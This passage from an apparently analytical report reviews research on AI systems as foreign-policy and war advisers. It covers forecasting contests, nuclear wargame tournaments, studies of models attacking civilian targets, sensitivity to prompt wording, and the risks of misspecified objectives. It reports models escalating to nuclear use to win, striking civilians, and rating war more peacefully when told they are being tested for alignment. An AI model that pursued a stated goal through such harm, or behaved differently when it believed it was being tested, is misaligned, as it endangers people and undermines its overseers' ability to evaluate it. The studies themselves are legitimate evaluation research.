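Strategy also requires choosing between alternatives. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested this with 30 American technology projects that were raising money from the public on Kickstarter. All 30 had launched after the models' training data ended, and nobody knew how much they would raise. Each model compared every project with every other, in both orders, which made 870 comparisons. The researchers turned each model's comparisons into a ranking and later checked it against the money each project raised. They also tested 346 managers recruited online and three investors with MBA training.

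The measure of success was rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. People scored between 0.04 and 0.45. Several models scored above 0.60, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. It put about 79% of the pairs in the right order, while the best human got roughly 60% right. Combining the forecasts of people and models did not beat the best model alone.

The models could not have had access to the results, so this is good evidence that they can predict something difficult. It is weaker evidence about strategy between states, because Kickstarter's backers were not hiding their intentions or reacting to the forecasts, as a rival government would. The researchers also gave everyone the same descriptions, so no one had to find out what was going on. And the models were competing against weaker forecasters than the bots on Metaculus face.

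None of these contests makes the forecaster carry out a plan. Liam Wilkinson, who builds AI for governments at the Tony Blair Institute and started this work at 10 Downing Street, looked for a test that would. In *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke*, he explains that he first wrote 3,497 multiple-choice questions about British law and government. GPT-5 got 99.26% of them right, and he decided that he had measured recall. He then used 76 software tools to connect models to Civilization VI, a strategy game with six ways to win. Unlike a human player, who can see the map, the AI agent gets information about the game only as text, and only when it requests it.

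In one game, the agent built a dominant trade network, formed alliances on every border, and was close to a diplomatic victory. Meanwhile, French culture spread into every city on the map for about a hundred turns. By the time the agent noticed, it had no peaceful way to stop France. It destroyed Toulouse with nuclear weapons on turn 305, but France still won.

*CivBench* (2026), a research paper that uses the same game and also has 76 tools, suggests that this was more than bad luck. Over games of more than 300 turns, it found "consistent under-monitoring and commitment failures despite tool access", meaning in part that the agents often didn't check information they could have looked up. *CivBench* is a self-described pilot with only 23 usable games across four families of models, so it can't rank the models. But the weakness it found is serious for an adviser, because an AI system that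 answers questions well may still fail to notice a slow change that nobody has asked about. A leader's staff would have to make it check regularly.

### The Iran memo

The World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* describes the closest thing to a public test of AI advice on a real war. After the United States joined Israel in attacking Iran in 2026, Alex de Waal, a conflict researcher at Tufts University, asked Claude to write the memorandum that Trump's national security adviser might have written before the attack. Claude wrote it in about four minutes. De Waal had told it to use only public material from 26 February 2026 or earlier, and to cover the possible outcomes and Iranian retaliation. He also specified that the attack would start by killing Iran's supreme leader.

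The memo warned that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz, activate allied armed groups and strike American and Gulf facilities before the military situation became clear. It gave a 10–15% chance of rapid political collapse in Iran, 40–50% of a prolonged regional war, and 35–45% of a stalemate that strengthened the hardliners. It gave no probability for a deal with factions of the Revolutionary Guards, similar to what had happened in Venezuela, describing that outcome as too speculative. It noted that Israel might accept a collapse of the Iranian state while the United States needed a stable successor, and said the two governments should agree before the operation began on whose target list applied. It also recommended that the administration weigh alternatives such as sanctions and covert sabotage.

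This is a competent memo. *Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner, 2026) says Trump was certain that the Iranian government would collapse before it could close the strait. If that is right, the memo's warning about the strait was important. However, analysts had worried for decades that Iran might close the strait. Claude could have repeated this standard warning without any special foresight, although it may have been exactly what the president needed.

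The memo is weak evidence of forecasting skill because de Waal requested it after the attack. Claude may have learned what happened from its training data or from a web search. De Waal checked the memo's sources and found that all were dated 26 February or earlier, but knowledge of later events could still have influenced which sources Claude chose and which dangers it emphasised. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* cites research showing that telling a model to "pretend not to know" an outcome does not reliably make it reason as if it did not know.

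De Waal's question was also shaped by hindsight, because he asked about the operation he already knew Trump had chosen. The scenarios are hard to score even now, because a prolonged regional war could also strengthen Iran's hardliners. A fair test would have several AI systems and human experts write dated memos before a decision, with outcomes clear enough for someone else to judge. Governments could easily do this in secret with their own decisions.

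### Can AI put an end to surprise?

Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian version of The Economist's report on AI forecasting, asks whether prediction has limits that neither people nor AI can overcome. Joel Brenner, who ran US counterintelligence policy and now teaches at MIT, is sure it does. He argues that AI will not free governments from strategic surprise, such as an attack their intelligence services did not expect.

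Some of his reasons are practical. Agencies can't collect enough information about closed states such as North Korea, and adversaries plant false information. AI systems also learn from the past, so they may miss events without precedent. Before the missile crisis, the United States stopped flying U-2s over Cuba for 38 days, and CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviets had no offensive missiles there, since they had never done anything like that before. Leaders may also refuse to believe a warning. Israel's military intelligence chief was certain in 1973 that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it would.

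Brenner's deeper reason is that the future isn't fixed. Small errors in describing the present can grow into large errors in a forecast, as they do with the weather. Politics is even harder to forecast than the weather because governments react to each other, whereas preparing for rain doesn't change whether it rains. Brenner also cites Handel's paradox, which is that the riskier an attack looks, the less the victim expects it, and so the less risky it becomes.

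Brenner is right that AI can't prevent all surprises, but that is easy to show. Most of his examples are failures by people, such as the CIA's mistake in 1962, though an AI system might have made that mistake too. A leader choosing an adviser needs to know whether AI would miss fewer events than human analysts, and in the contests the best bots do about as well as the best people. Brenner also goes too far when he calls the future "not amenable to probabilistic quantification", because forecasters consistently score better than they would by guessing.

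Forecasting contests are still a poor test of whether AI can anticipate surprises, because someone has already thought of each question. In 1941 senior American officers refused to wargame an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought it too improbable, and they would not have asked an AI to forecast one for the same reason. AI could help a little by forecasting thousands of unlikely attacks that no human team would have time to consider, but only if officials took the results seriously.

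Forecasting contests may even reward the wrong habits for advising on war and diplomacy. Metaculus instructs its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible, and about two thirds of the yes-or-no questions in its spring contest had the answer no. But a surprise attack is a break from the status quo. Recent progress in AI has also broken with the past, and according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI had solved one by November.

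A forecast of a 5% chance can still be useful if the leader acts on it. The board that reviewed the Soviet war scare made a similar point about unlikely dangers. But success would be hard to recognise, because if a warning led a government to mobilise and the enemy then called off its attack, the forecast would look like a false alarm.

### Why nobody can score a whole strategy

Kennedy chose a blockade over an air strike in 1962, and the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba. Nobody can rerun the crisis with an air strike, so the outcome doesn't prove that the blockade was the better choice. Pozniak and Sania (2026) argue in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that problems like this occur throughout foreign policy.

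A government has no fixed list of moves. It can combine threats, offers and legal measures in countless ways, and can even negotiate away the institutions that set the rules. A multiple-choice test therefore can't show whether an AI system could invent an option, such as Kennedy's blockade of Cuba. Examiners also often can't say what the right reading of a situation was, even years later, because governments keep some of their aims private and deliberately mislead each other.

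There is no agreed measure of success either. Governments want security, legitimacy, economic advantage and political survival at home at the same time, and people disagree about how much each is worth. Some might see the US agreement to remove its missiles from Turkey during the Cuban missile crisis as a small concession for peace, while others might see it as giving in to blackmail. Test designers who awarded points for only one of those answers would be taking a political position.

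Few researchers have tested AI on foreign policy. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records of research published since 2018, mainly by title and abstract, and found 12 papers that did. Five dealt with real-world matters such as military decisions and territorial disputes, and the other seven used games such as Diplomacy and Civilization. The count is more informative than the share, about 0.015%, because most AI research has no reason to mention foreign policy. However, a search of titles and abstracts will miss some work, and governments may have done secret tests.

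Their remedy is to stop looking for a single score and test smaller tasks that have a definite product.

| Task | What the AI system produces | What examiners can check |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping the parties | A list of each party's interests and constraints | Whether it leaves anyone out, cites its sources and marks uncertainty |
| Detecting signs of escalation | A risk assessment with links to evidence | Whether its probabilities prove accurate, how many false alarms it raises and whether an adversary can fool it |
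| Generating options | A menu of policies | Whether they are legal, include peaceful alternatives and set out the trade-offs |
| Reviewing draft agreements | Clauses, caveats and obligations that need attention | Whether it cites the text accurately and notices ambiguity |
| Monitoring agreements | An assessment of who is complying | Whether it handles conflicting sources and stays consistent over time |

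Pozniak and Sania want examiners, wherever possible, to compare people working alone, AI working alone, and people working with AI. The US Army War College's trial with generals had no such comparison. Several of these tests could be run fairly cheaply on old cases, provided the models had not already learned how those cases ended.

A system could pass all five tasks and still give bad advice, because none of them tests how well it recommends one option over others. Pozniak and Sania leave that recommendation to an accountable human. If an AI adviser makes it instead, the recommendation would need to be checked in some other way.

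## What do AI systems recommend in simulated crises?

Researchers can put AI systems into invented crises and record what they choose or recommend, though nobody can score a whole strategy. The results depend heavily on the test's setup. In one 2026 experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recommended a nuclear strike almost every time, and in another it almost never did.

### How a crisis simulation works

A simulation has a scenario, players, a list of possible moves and a referee. Each player learns from the scenario which country it leads, how strong that country is and what has just happened. An AI player gets this information as text, usually with a record of earlier turns, and replies with a move, often with reasons. The referee decides what the moves achieved, and the next turn begins. Some tests have no referee or turns and consist of a single question.

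The referee can be a rulebook, a person or another AI system, and the choice affects the results. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, took 378 player actions from nine games of an exercise about an AI security incident, kept the dice rolls the same and changed only the referee's method. Running an AI referee a second time changed 14–16% of the outcomes when it could rule freely, and 3–6% when it could only adjust a number from the rulebook. Nine games is a small sample, but a finding that depends on a few free rulings could easily disappear on a second run.

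The first well-known experiments with language models date from 2024 and used models that are now very old. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for invented nations while another model described the consequences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. The most escalatory and unpredictable model was the only one not trained on human ratings of its answers, according to the researchers' brief for Stanford HAI, a university AI institute. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that changes to the scenario affected the models'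 answers.

### A nuclear tournament

The most detailed recent experiment is a tournament in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played the leader of a nuclear power. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Of the two countries in the game, Alpha has better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while Beta has a bigger army and 347 warheads. Payne based them loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, and the leaders' profiles fit Kennedy and Khrushchev fairly well.

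In each turn, a model assesses the situation and its opponent, then forecasts the opponent's next action. It then chooses a signal, which announces what it will do, and an action, which is what it actually does. The two can differ, so a model can bluff. Both sides choose at the same time, so neither can wait and react.

The actions come from a ladder of 30 options that runs from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a value, from −95 to 1,000, but the models received only written descriptions. To simulate accidents, the game replaces between 5% and 15% of nuclear-level actions with more severe ones, and it tells only the side whose action was replaced that this was an accident.

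The side that takes the more severe action gains territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a lead of 5 points wins the game outright. Fighting also wears down both sides' forces. If nobody has won by the last turn, the side that is ahead wins. The scenario set a deadline in 12 of the 21 games.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | All wins |
|---|---|---|---|
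| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |

*Games between two copies of the same model are left out.*

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and acted accordingly, and its opponents learned to take advantage of this. When there was a deadline, it escalated if it was about to lose. In one game, it showed restraint for 18 turns and launched a nuclear campaign on the nineteenth. In another, Claude was close to total victory on the second-to-last turn. Claude took GPT-5.2's unfulfilled threats as a sign of weakening resolve, and lost when GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear attack.

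The reversal is striking, but Claude's 100% comes from only six games and GPT-5.2's 0% from only four. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot be sure that the deadline caused the reversal. Still, anyone who tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have thought it very cautious.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets near the fighting. Claude used them in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose lesser nuclear actions that accidents turned into all-out war. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks whose aftermath Payne could observe.

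In 329 turns of Payne's simulated crises, no model chose any of the eight options for giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest action the models chose was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence, but without conceding anything. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that the models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

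The scoring probably explains a lot of this. In Payne's game, one side's gain is the other's loss, and the models had access to the score. Making a concession could only lose a side territory, and avoiding war earned no points. The game has no equivalent of the trade that ended the Cuban missile crisis, which both governments preferred to fighting.

The rules can't be the whole explanation, because models behaved differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, even though one was slowly losing territory. When Claude played itself, nuclear weapons were first used on turn 4 and the game ended on turn 7.

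The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, roughly three times as many as Kennedy's advisers spoke in their recorded meetings in 1962. Much of the reasoning is sensible, but it did not always affect what the models did. In one turn Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", and then escalated to a strategic nuclear threat. Even if an AI adviser's memo lists the right risks, a president can't assume that its recommendation takes them into account.

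The models' forecasts had a similar weakness. They were fairly accurate in the open-ended games, but in the deadline games they could fail badly at the decisive moment. In the game that GPT-5.2 ended on turn 19, Gemini had just predicted an all-out conventional effort. Another of Payne's examples is less convincing. Gemini predicted a nuclear threat just before GPT-5.2 destroyed Gemini, and Payne counts this as a failed forecast. But GPT-5.2 had chosen to threaten Gemini with a final nuclear warning, and an accident turned the warning into an attack.

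Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) warned against extrapolating the results to the real world, because the governments in the scenarios often faced a first strike or annihilation. All three developers have since released far stronger models, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the tournament with them. A repeat would be cheap to run and would show whether the refusal to concede came from the 2025 generation of models or from the rules.

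### Comparing models with people and with the law

Payne's tournament had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have conceded more under the same rules. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people, using four exercises that instructors had written for American university students. The exercises covered the Middle East; the United States, China and Taiwan; the Arctic and Greenland; and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students represented a government or an organisation, and in each round it chose one economic, one security and one political action from short lists. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, then got the same briefings and lists.

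In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time, with Gemini and Claude the closest. In the second round, this fell to 16% to 33%. Each list had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students about 17% to 33% of the time, which is about the same as the models' second-round agreement. Agreement was highest in the wildfire scenario and lowest in the Arctic scenario.

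The models also chose much more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The students escalated too, but overall their choices were moderate compared with the models'. If the instructors offered harsher options in the second round, that explains some of the increase. The models justified their choices mostly in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk, even as the choices became more severe.

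A model that disagreed with the students wasn't necessarily wrong, since the students were not diplomats and nobody knows whose choices would have worked better. The experiment shows that a model can't simply stand in for human players, at least after the first round. Knowing how often two groups of students disagreed with each other would be more useful.

The law of war offers a firmer standard than students' opinions, because it forbids deliberate attacks on civilian objects. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts in three regions, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 directing the countries involved. All three models attacked civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini averaged 0.90.

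Drinkall also gave each strike a value for the civilian casualties it would cause. The average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so the models accepted more harm as the wars went on. These models are older than Payne's, and the numbers probably don't describe current models. But the rise resembles what happened in the students' exercises, and a single question at the start of a crisis would not reveal it. A staff testing an AI adviser should therefore do so late in a simulated war as well as on the first day.

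### Recommendations for different countries

In all these experiments the models made decisions, whereas the Futures Lab at CSIS has asked models for recommendations. Its latest test, run with the company Scale AI, covers nuclear policy. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about a country called Actor A, then made versions by filling in the names of real countries. They asked eight models every version of every question five times and got about 380,000 answers.

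Half of the scenarios are crises in which the model recommends one of five courses: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, use of conventional force, a nuclear threat, or use of nuclear weapons. The models recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They recommended nuclear threats far more often, and threats and use together made up between 8% of answers for ERNIE and 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

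A model that is restrained in a crisis is not necessarily cooperative in other situations. Claude was among the least forceful models in the crisis scenarios, but in the arms control scenarios it advised against cooperating more often than five of the other seven models. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation in 58% of crises, more than any other model, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9%. Every model almost always answered no when asked whether a country should build nuclear weapons.

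The advice also depended on which country the models were advising. They recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of the differences may make strategic sense, so they may not be bias. Pakistan's real policy, for example, is to threaten early nuclear use to deter attack by a stronger conventional army. In a smaller sample where the models could write their own answers, a quarter of the responses for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

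Another possibility is that the models predicted what governments would do instead of recommending what they should do. For example, a model that learned about North Korea from decades of news reports may have predicted its government's next move. An adviser who confused the two would be of little use to a leader.

An earlier CSIS test, *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, seems to have found the opposite. Across its 400 scenarios, the models were more likely to recommend escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. In the newer test, the models recommended nuclear options least often to the United States, France ranked alongside Russia, and China came just below Britain. The two results may be compatible, because the earlier test used older models and counted every kind of escalation, and a country with strong conventional forces can escalate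 a long way without mentioning nuclear weapons. But a government should not rely on either ranking to predict how its own system will behave.

Perhaps the most important result for a leader's staff is how often the models gave conflicting answers to the same question. All five answers to a crisis question agreed only 43% of the time. On 24% of the crisis questions (42% for DeepSeek), a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president who asked once would see one confident recommendation and not know that the next run might have advised the opposite. Staff can address this fairly easily by asking many times and reporting how much the answers vary. Consistency alone doesn't make a model's advice good, though, since Gemini was both the most consistent model in crises and the most likely to recommend nuclear use.

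### How much wording matters

Jensen and colleagues added two sentences to some of the crisis questions, one saying that the country's survival was in danger and one raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. Three of the eight models then recommended nuclear options significantly more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Other researchers have found much larger effects from smaller changes.

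*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) cast nine models as the strategic adviser to a country with nuclear weapons, in the last round of a contest with a country that has none. The prompt told the model that its leaders expected it to win, that a launch would win immediately and that the enemy could not retaliate, but did not mention civilians. In one version, the model's side was certain to win without launching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40% of runs when the prompt was in English, but in none when the same prompt was in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53% of runs in English and 13% in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

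Touchent then tried to separate the effect of the prompt's language from that of the language in which the model reasons. With an English prompt, Claude Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English, 37% when told to reason in Japanese, and 40% when given no instruction about reasoning. The difference between the first two rates is good evidence that the language of reasoning matters. The 93% may be the surprising result, because merely telling the model to write out its analysis in English more than doubled its launch rate. A staff member could easily add such an instruction without expecting it to affect the recommendation.

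Newer models are also sensitive to wording. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to imagine leading a country and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Each question described five factors as either high or low: the chance of success, support at home, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Every model rated each of the 32 possible combinations ten times. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start.

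With that sentence, the average rating for starting a war fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and the rating fell for all 20 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models without the sentence, but with it, civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and to support at home. The weight they gave to civilian deaths did not clearly increase across the models.

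One interpretation is that models behave better when they detect that they are being tested. If so, safety tests that are identified as tests will make a model look more peaceful than it is in use. Chupilkin avoids calling this deception. Another interpretation is that the sentence works as an instruction. Mentioning human values tells the model what to prioritize, so a model that then gives less weight to victory is doing roughly what it was asked. The experiment can't distinguish between these interpretations because it changed only that sentence. Either way, a government that tests a system with one prompt and uses it with another may get different advice from what it saw in testing.

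### From playing a leader to advising one

GPT-5.2 took part in four of these experiments, which makes it possible to compare the tests while keeping the model the same.

| Experiment | Role of GPT-5.2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Leader of a nuclear power who wins by gaining territory | Used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and 100% of games with one |
| Touchent | Adviser whose leaders expect to win and whose enemy cannot retaliate | Launched a nuclear strike in 93–100% of runs |
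| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser recommending a course to a named country | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Solopova and colleagues | Decision-maker for governments and organisations | Increased the severity of its actions less than most other models |

The percentages do not all measure the same thing. Payne's games can last 40 turns, and a game counts if it includes a single nuclear strike, so Payne's figures would be higher than those of Jensen and colleagues even if the model behaved identically on every turn. But that can't explain the difference between Touchent's result and that of Jensen and colleagues, because both studies asked for one decision at a time. Touchent's prompt made winning the goal and removed every downside of launching. No real president would want to win on those terms, but the prompt did not include anything else the model's leaders cared about.

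Results from games with a winner are therefore weak evidence of how often an AI adviser would recommend force to a real government. They do show that a model told to win may pursue victory even when the consequences would appall its user. Some models were less prone to this than others. In Touchent's test, Claude Opus 4.6 received the same English instructions as GPT-5.2 but never launched unless its side would otherwise lose.

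Playing a leader also differs from advising one because an adviser can do more than choose a move. Human advisers can say that they need more information, suggest a private message to the other side, or present three options and explain the drawbacks of each. A model that must pick from a list of five moves can do none of these. When Jensen and colleagues let the models answer "none of the above" on a sample of questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. The fixed list had forced them to choose between cooperating and refusing. Some of the rigidity that researchers find in AI systems probably comes from lists like these.

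A model may also refuse to give advice. Touchent found that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, and got them all to engage only by presenting the decision as a board game. Refusals were very rare in the CSIS test, which asked for a choice from a list. A real request would differ from both tests because it would include classified reports and names the model recognises, and would come from a user whose views the model may tend to agree with. None of the experiments measured whether a leader who reads the recommendation accepts it, argues with it or ignores it.

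The differences between models seem to be the results most likely to carry over to real crises. Models gave different advice in all of these experiments, so a government that buys one system instead of another is also choosing, perhaps without noticing, how readily its adviser will suggest force. Its staff could test for this by giving several systems the same realistic questions in varied wording.

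### If both sides rely on AI

The same tendencies could matter more if rival governments both took their strategy from AI systems. Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, imagines a future in which AI models guide national strategy and mostly compete against other models. He had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini work through strategy scenarios, respond to each other's moves and discuss what had happened. He calls the evidence anecdotal.

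Mazarr expects AI strategists to make dozens of moves a day, constantly probing for an advantage. The other experiments can't test this because their designers fixed how many moves each side could make, but there is some evidence against constant probing. GPT-5.2 was passive in Payne's open-ended games, and in the students' exercises the models' explanations for their choices were mainly about cooperation, with little about outmanoeuvring an opponent. How aggressive a contest between AI strategists becomes might depend mostly on which models the two governments buy and what goals they set for them.

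Mazarr also concludes that even models that understand the risk of escalation can be drawn into a spiral of moves and countermoves. Payne's tournament supports this. In a game between two copies of Claude, one described the crisis as an "extremely dangerous escalatory spiral", reasoned that backing down would encourage rivals everywhere, and chose an expanded nuclear campaign. But the 40-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2 had no spiral, so two AI strategists don't always lead each other into war.

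He worries most that strategy will move so fast that leaders can only watch. He doubts they would ever hand over every decision to AI, but thinks they might become afraid to intervene once the other side was moving at machine speed. Nobody has tested this. Payne's models took turns without a time limit, and no human leader was there to overrule them.

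## Is advice capped by the leader's ability to state objectives?

Several models in Touchent's test usually launched a nuclear strike when the prompt gave them no aim except winning. The stated-objectives limit generalizes this problem. It holds that a leader who can't say what he or she wants can't get good advice from anyone, human or machine. This could mean three things, and only one of them would give a government a reason to avoid a more capable adviser.

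### The argument

This version is a reconstruction, with parts from several writers.

1. Advice is good to the extent that following it serves the principal's actual aims.
2. An adviser learns those aims only from the objectives the principal states.
3. No principal can state his or her actual aims completely and correctly.
4. A more skilful adviser serves the stated objectives better, but its skill does not correct them.
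5. Therefore the principal's ability to state objectives caps the quality of the advice, however skilful the adviser.

The idea that a leader's own limitations cap the value of advice is old. In chapter 23 of *The Prince*, written around 1513, Niccolò Machiavelli gave it as a universal rule that a prince who is not himself wise "cannot be well advised", in the translation quoted by LitCharts' study guide to the book. He allowed one exception, a prince who happens to hand all his affairs to one very shrewd man, but he thought such a man would soon take the state for himself. He expected counsellors to pursue their own interests, and an unwise prince to be unable to see through them or reconcile their advice. That is a wider failing than the one in the modern argument, being unable to state an aim, but both lie with the person receiving the advice, so hiring a better adviser doesn't cure them.

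Premise 4 depends on separating prediction from judgment. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. AI makes prediction easier, and they expect this to increase the demand for judgment, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. They put strategy and command among the tasks where people keep an advantage over machines, because the data are sparse and the judgments difficult. Their longer article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), concludes that relying more on AI will make people more important in war. Both works treat AI mainly as a tool for prediction. Current models also write options and recommend one, so people will keep making the judgments only if a government chooses to have them do so.

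M.L.R. Smith makes a similar argument about today's systems in his Military Strategy Magazine essay. He defines intelligence as the capacity to acquire, organise and reason from information, and thinks judgment will matter more as machines make intelligence abundant. But he leaves open whether AI might eventually exercise strategic judgment itself.

Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, expects that once AI matches people at every cognitive task, it will fully control at least the decisive early battles of a war, and that any country keeping humans in the loop will lose. He expects the commander's intent, a short statement of what an operation is for and how it should end, to become decisive. If he is right, stating the objective would be one of the few jobs left to humans, and nobody would have time to correct a badly stated objective during the battle.

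None of this shows how much a leader loses by stating an aim badly. A bad statement could waste a share of the adviser's skill, cap the quality of the advice however skilled the adviser is, or cause a more skilled adviser to do more harm.

### Multiplier: losing a share of the value

Imagine each course of action as an arrow. Its direction is the mix of results it produces, and its length is how much it achieves. A more skilful adviser can find longer arrows. Suppose the adviser can find arrows up to length R in every direction, so that the available courses of action fill a ball of radius R. The leader's stated aim points in one direction and the actual aim in another, with an angle t between them. The adviser recommends the longest arrow in the stated direction. Its worth to the leader is the part of its length that lies along the actual aim:

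value = R × cos t

*Illustration of the multiplier (invented numbers): what the advice is worth to the leader*

| Angle between stated and actual aim | Weak adviser (R = 5) | Good adviser (R = 10) | Excellent adviser (R = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 30° | 4.3 | 8.7 | 17.3 |
| 60° | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 120° | −2.5 | −5.0 | −10.0 |

A leader whose stated objective is 60 degrees away from the true one loses half the value of the advice, whatever the adviser's skill. This doesn't cap the value, because an adviser twice as good would make up the whole loss. An error of 30 degrees reduces the value by 13%, and one of 10 degrees reduces it by less than 2%.

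Clarity helps a leader more when the adviser is better. Narrowing the angle from 60 to 30 degrees adds 1.8 with the weak adviser and 7.3 with the excellent one. Goldfarb and Lindsay describe this kind of relationship, in which two things are complements, so their economics supports the multiplier but not the stronger claim that better advisers stop helping.

If the stated aim is more than 90 degrees from the actual one, pursuing it works against the actual aim, and a better adviser does more damage. A leader would have to be badly confused for this to happen, but it could. An American president in the early 1980s who wanted safety might have asked for decisive superiority over the Soviet Union, but the KGB used a model in which such superiority was a sign that the United States might attack.

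### Ceiling: a limit set by the world

No adviser can increase R without limit, because other governments refuse offers, armies have limited capabilities, and some goals are incompatible. If R has a maximum, the advice can never be worth more than that maximum times cos t.

These invented numbers illustrate the ceiling. R cannot exceed 12, and the leader's stated aim is 60 degrees off, so no advice can be worth more than 6. The leader's present staff reach R = 10, which is worth 5, so a perfect AI adviser would add only 1. Helping the leader narrow the angle to 30 degrees would add 3.7 with the same staff.

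The result reverses if the staff are poor. With R = 4 their advice is worth 2, so a perfect adviser would add 4, while the same gain in clarity would add only 1.5. The ceiling is real, but in practice it matters only to governments whose advice is already close to the best possible.

Nobody has measured how close the advice in any government comes to the limit set by the leader's ability to state objectives. The record of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 suggests that even a capable staff can fall well short of that limit, since nobody at the first meeting proposed the course Kennedy eventually took.

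### Reversal: when a better adviser does more harm

In the ball model, the leader keeps the same share of the value no matter how far the adviser pushes. But real aims often compete for the same resources, and the first gains toward an aim usually matter most.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the reversal. A leader has 8 units of influence to divide between winning concessions from a rival (a) and keeping the trust of allies (b), so a + b = 8. The leader values the result at √a + √b, but tells the adviser only about the concessions.

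| | Concessions (a), stated | Allies' trust (b), unstated | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any advice | 2 | 6 | 3.86 |
| With a weak adviser | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| With a strong adviser | 8 | 0 | 2.83 |

The weak adviser happens to reach the best possible division just as it can find no further options. The strong adviser keeps going until it has sacrificed the allies completely. Any adviser that pushes the concessions past 6 leaves the leader worse off than with no adviser.

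*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its model, a principal cares about several attributes of the world but states only some of them, and a machine improves the stated ones as far as limited resources allow. If the machine's efforts settle on a final state, every unstated attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the machine could still lower an unstated attribute to improve a stated one.

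Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they tell the system about only two of these. Whichever two they choose, the total value eventually falls below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under certain conditions, pursuing any incomplete objective eventually makes the principal worse off, with no limit to the loss.

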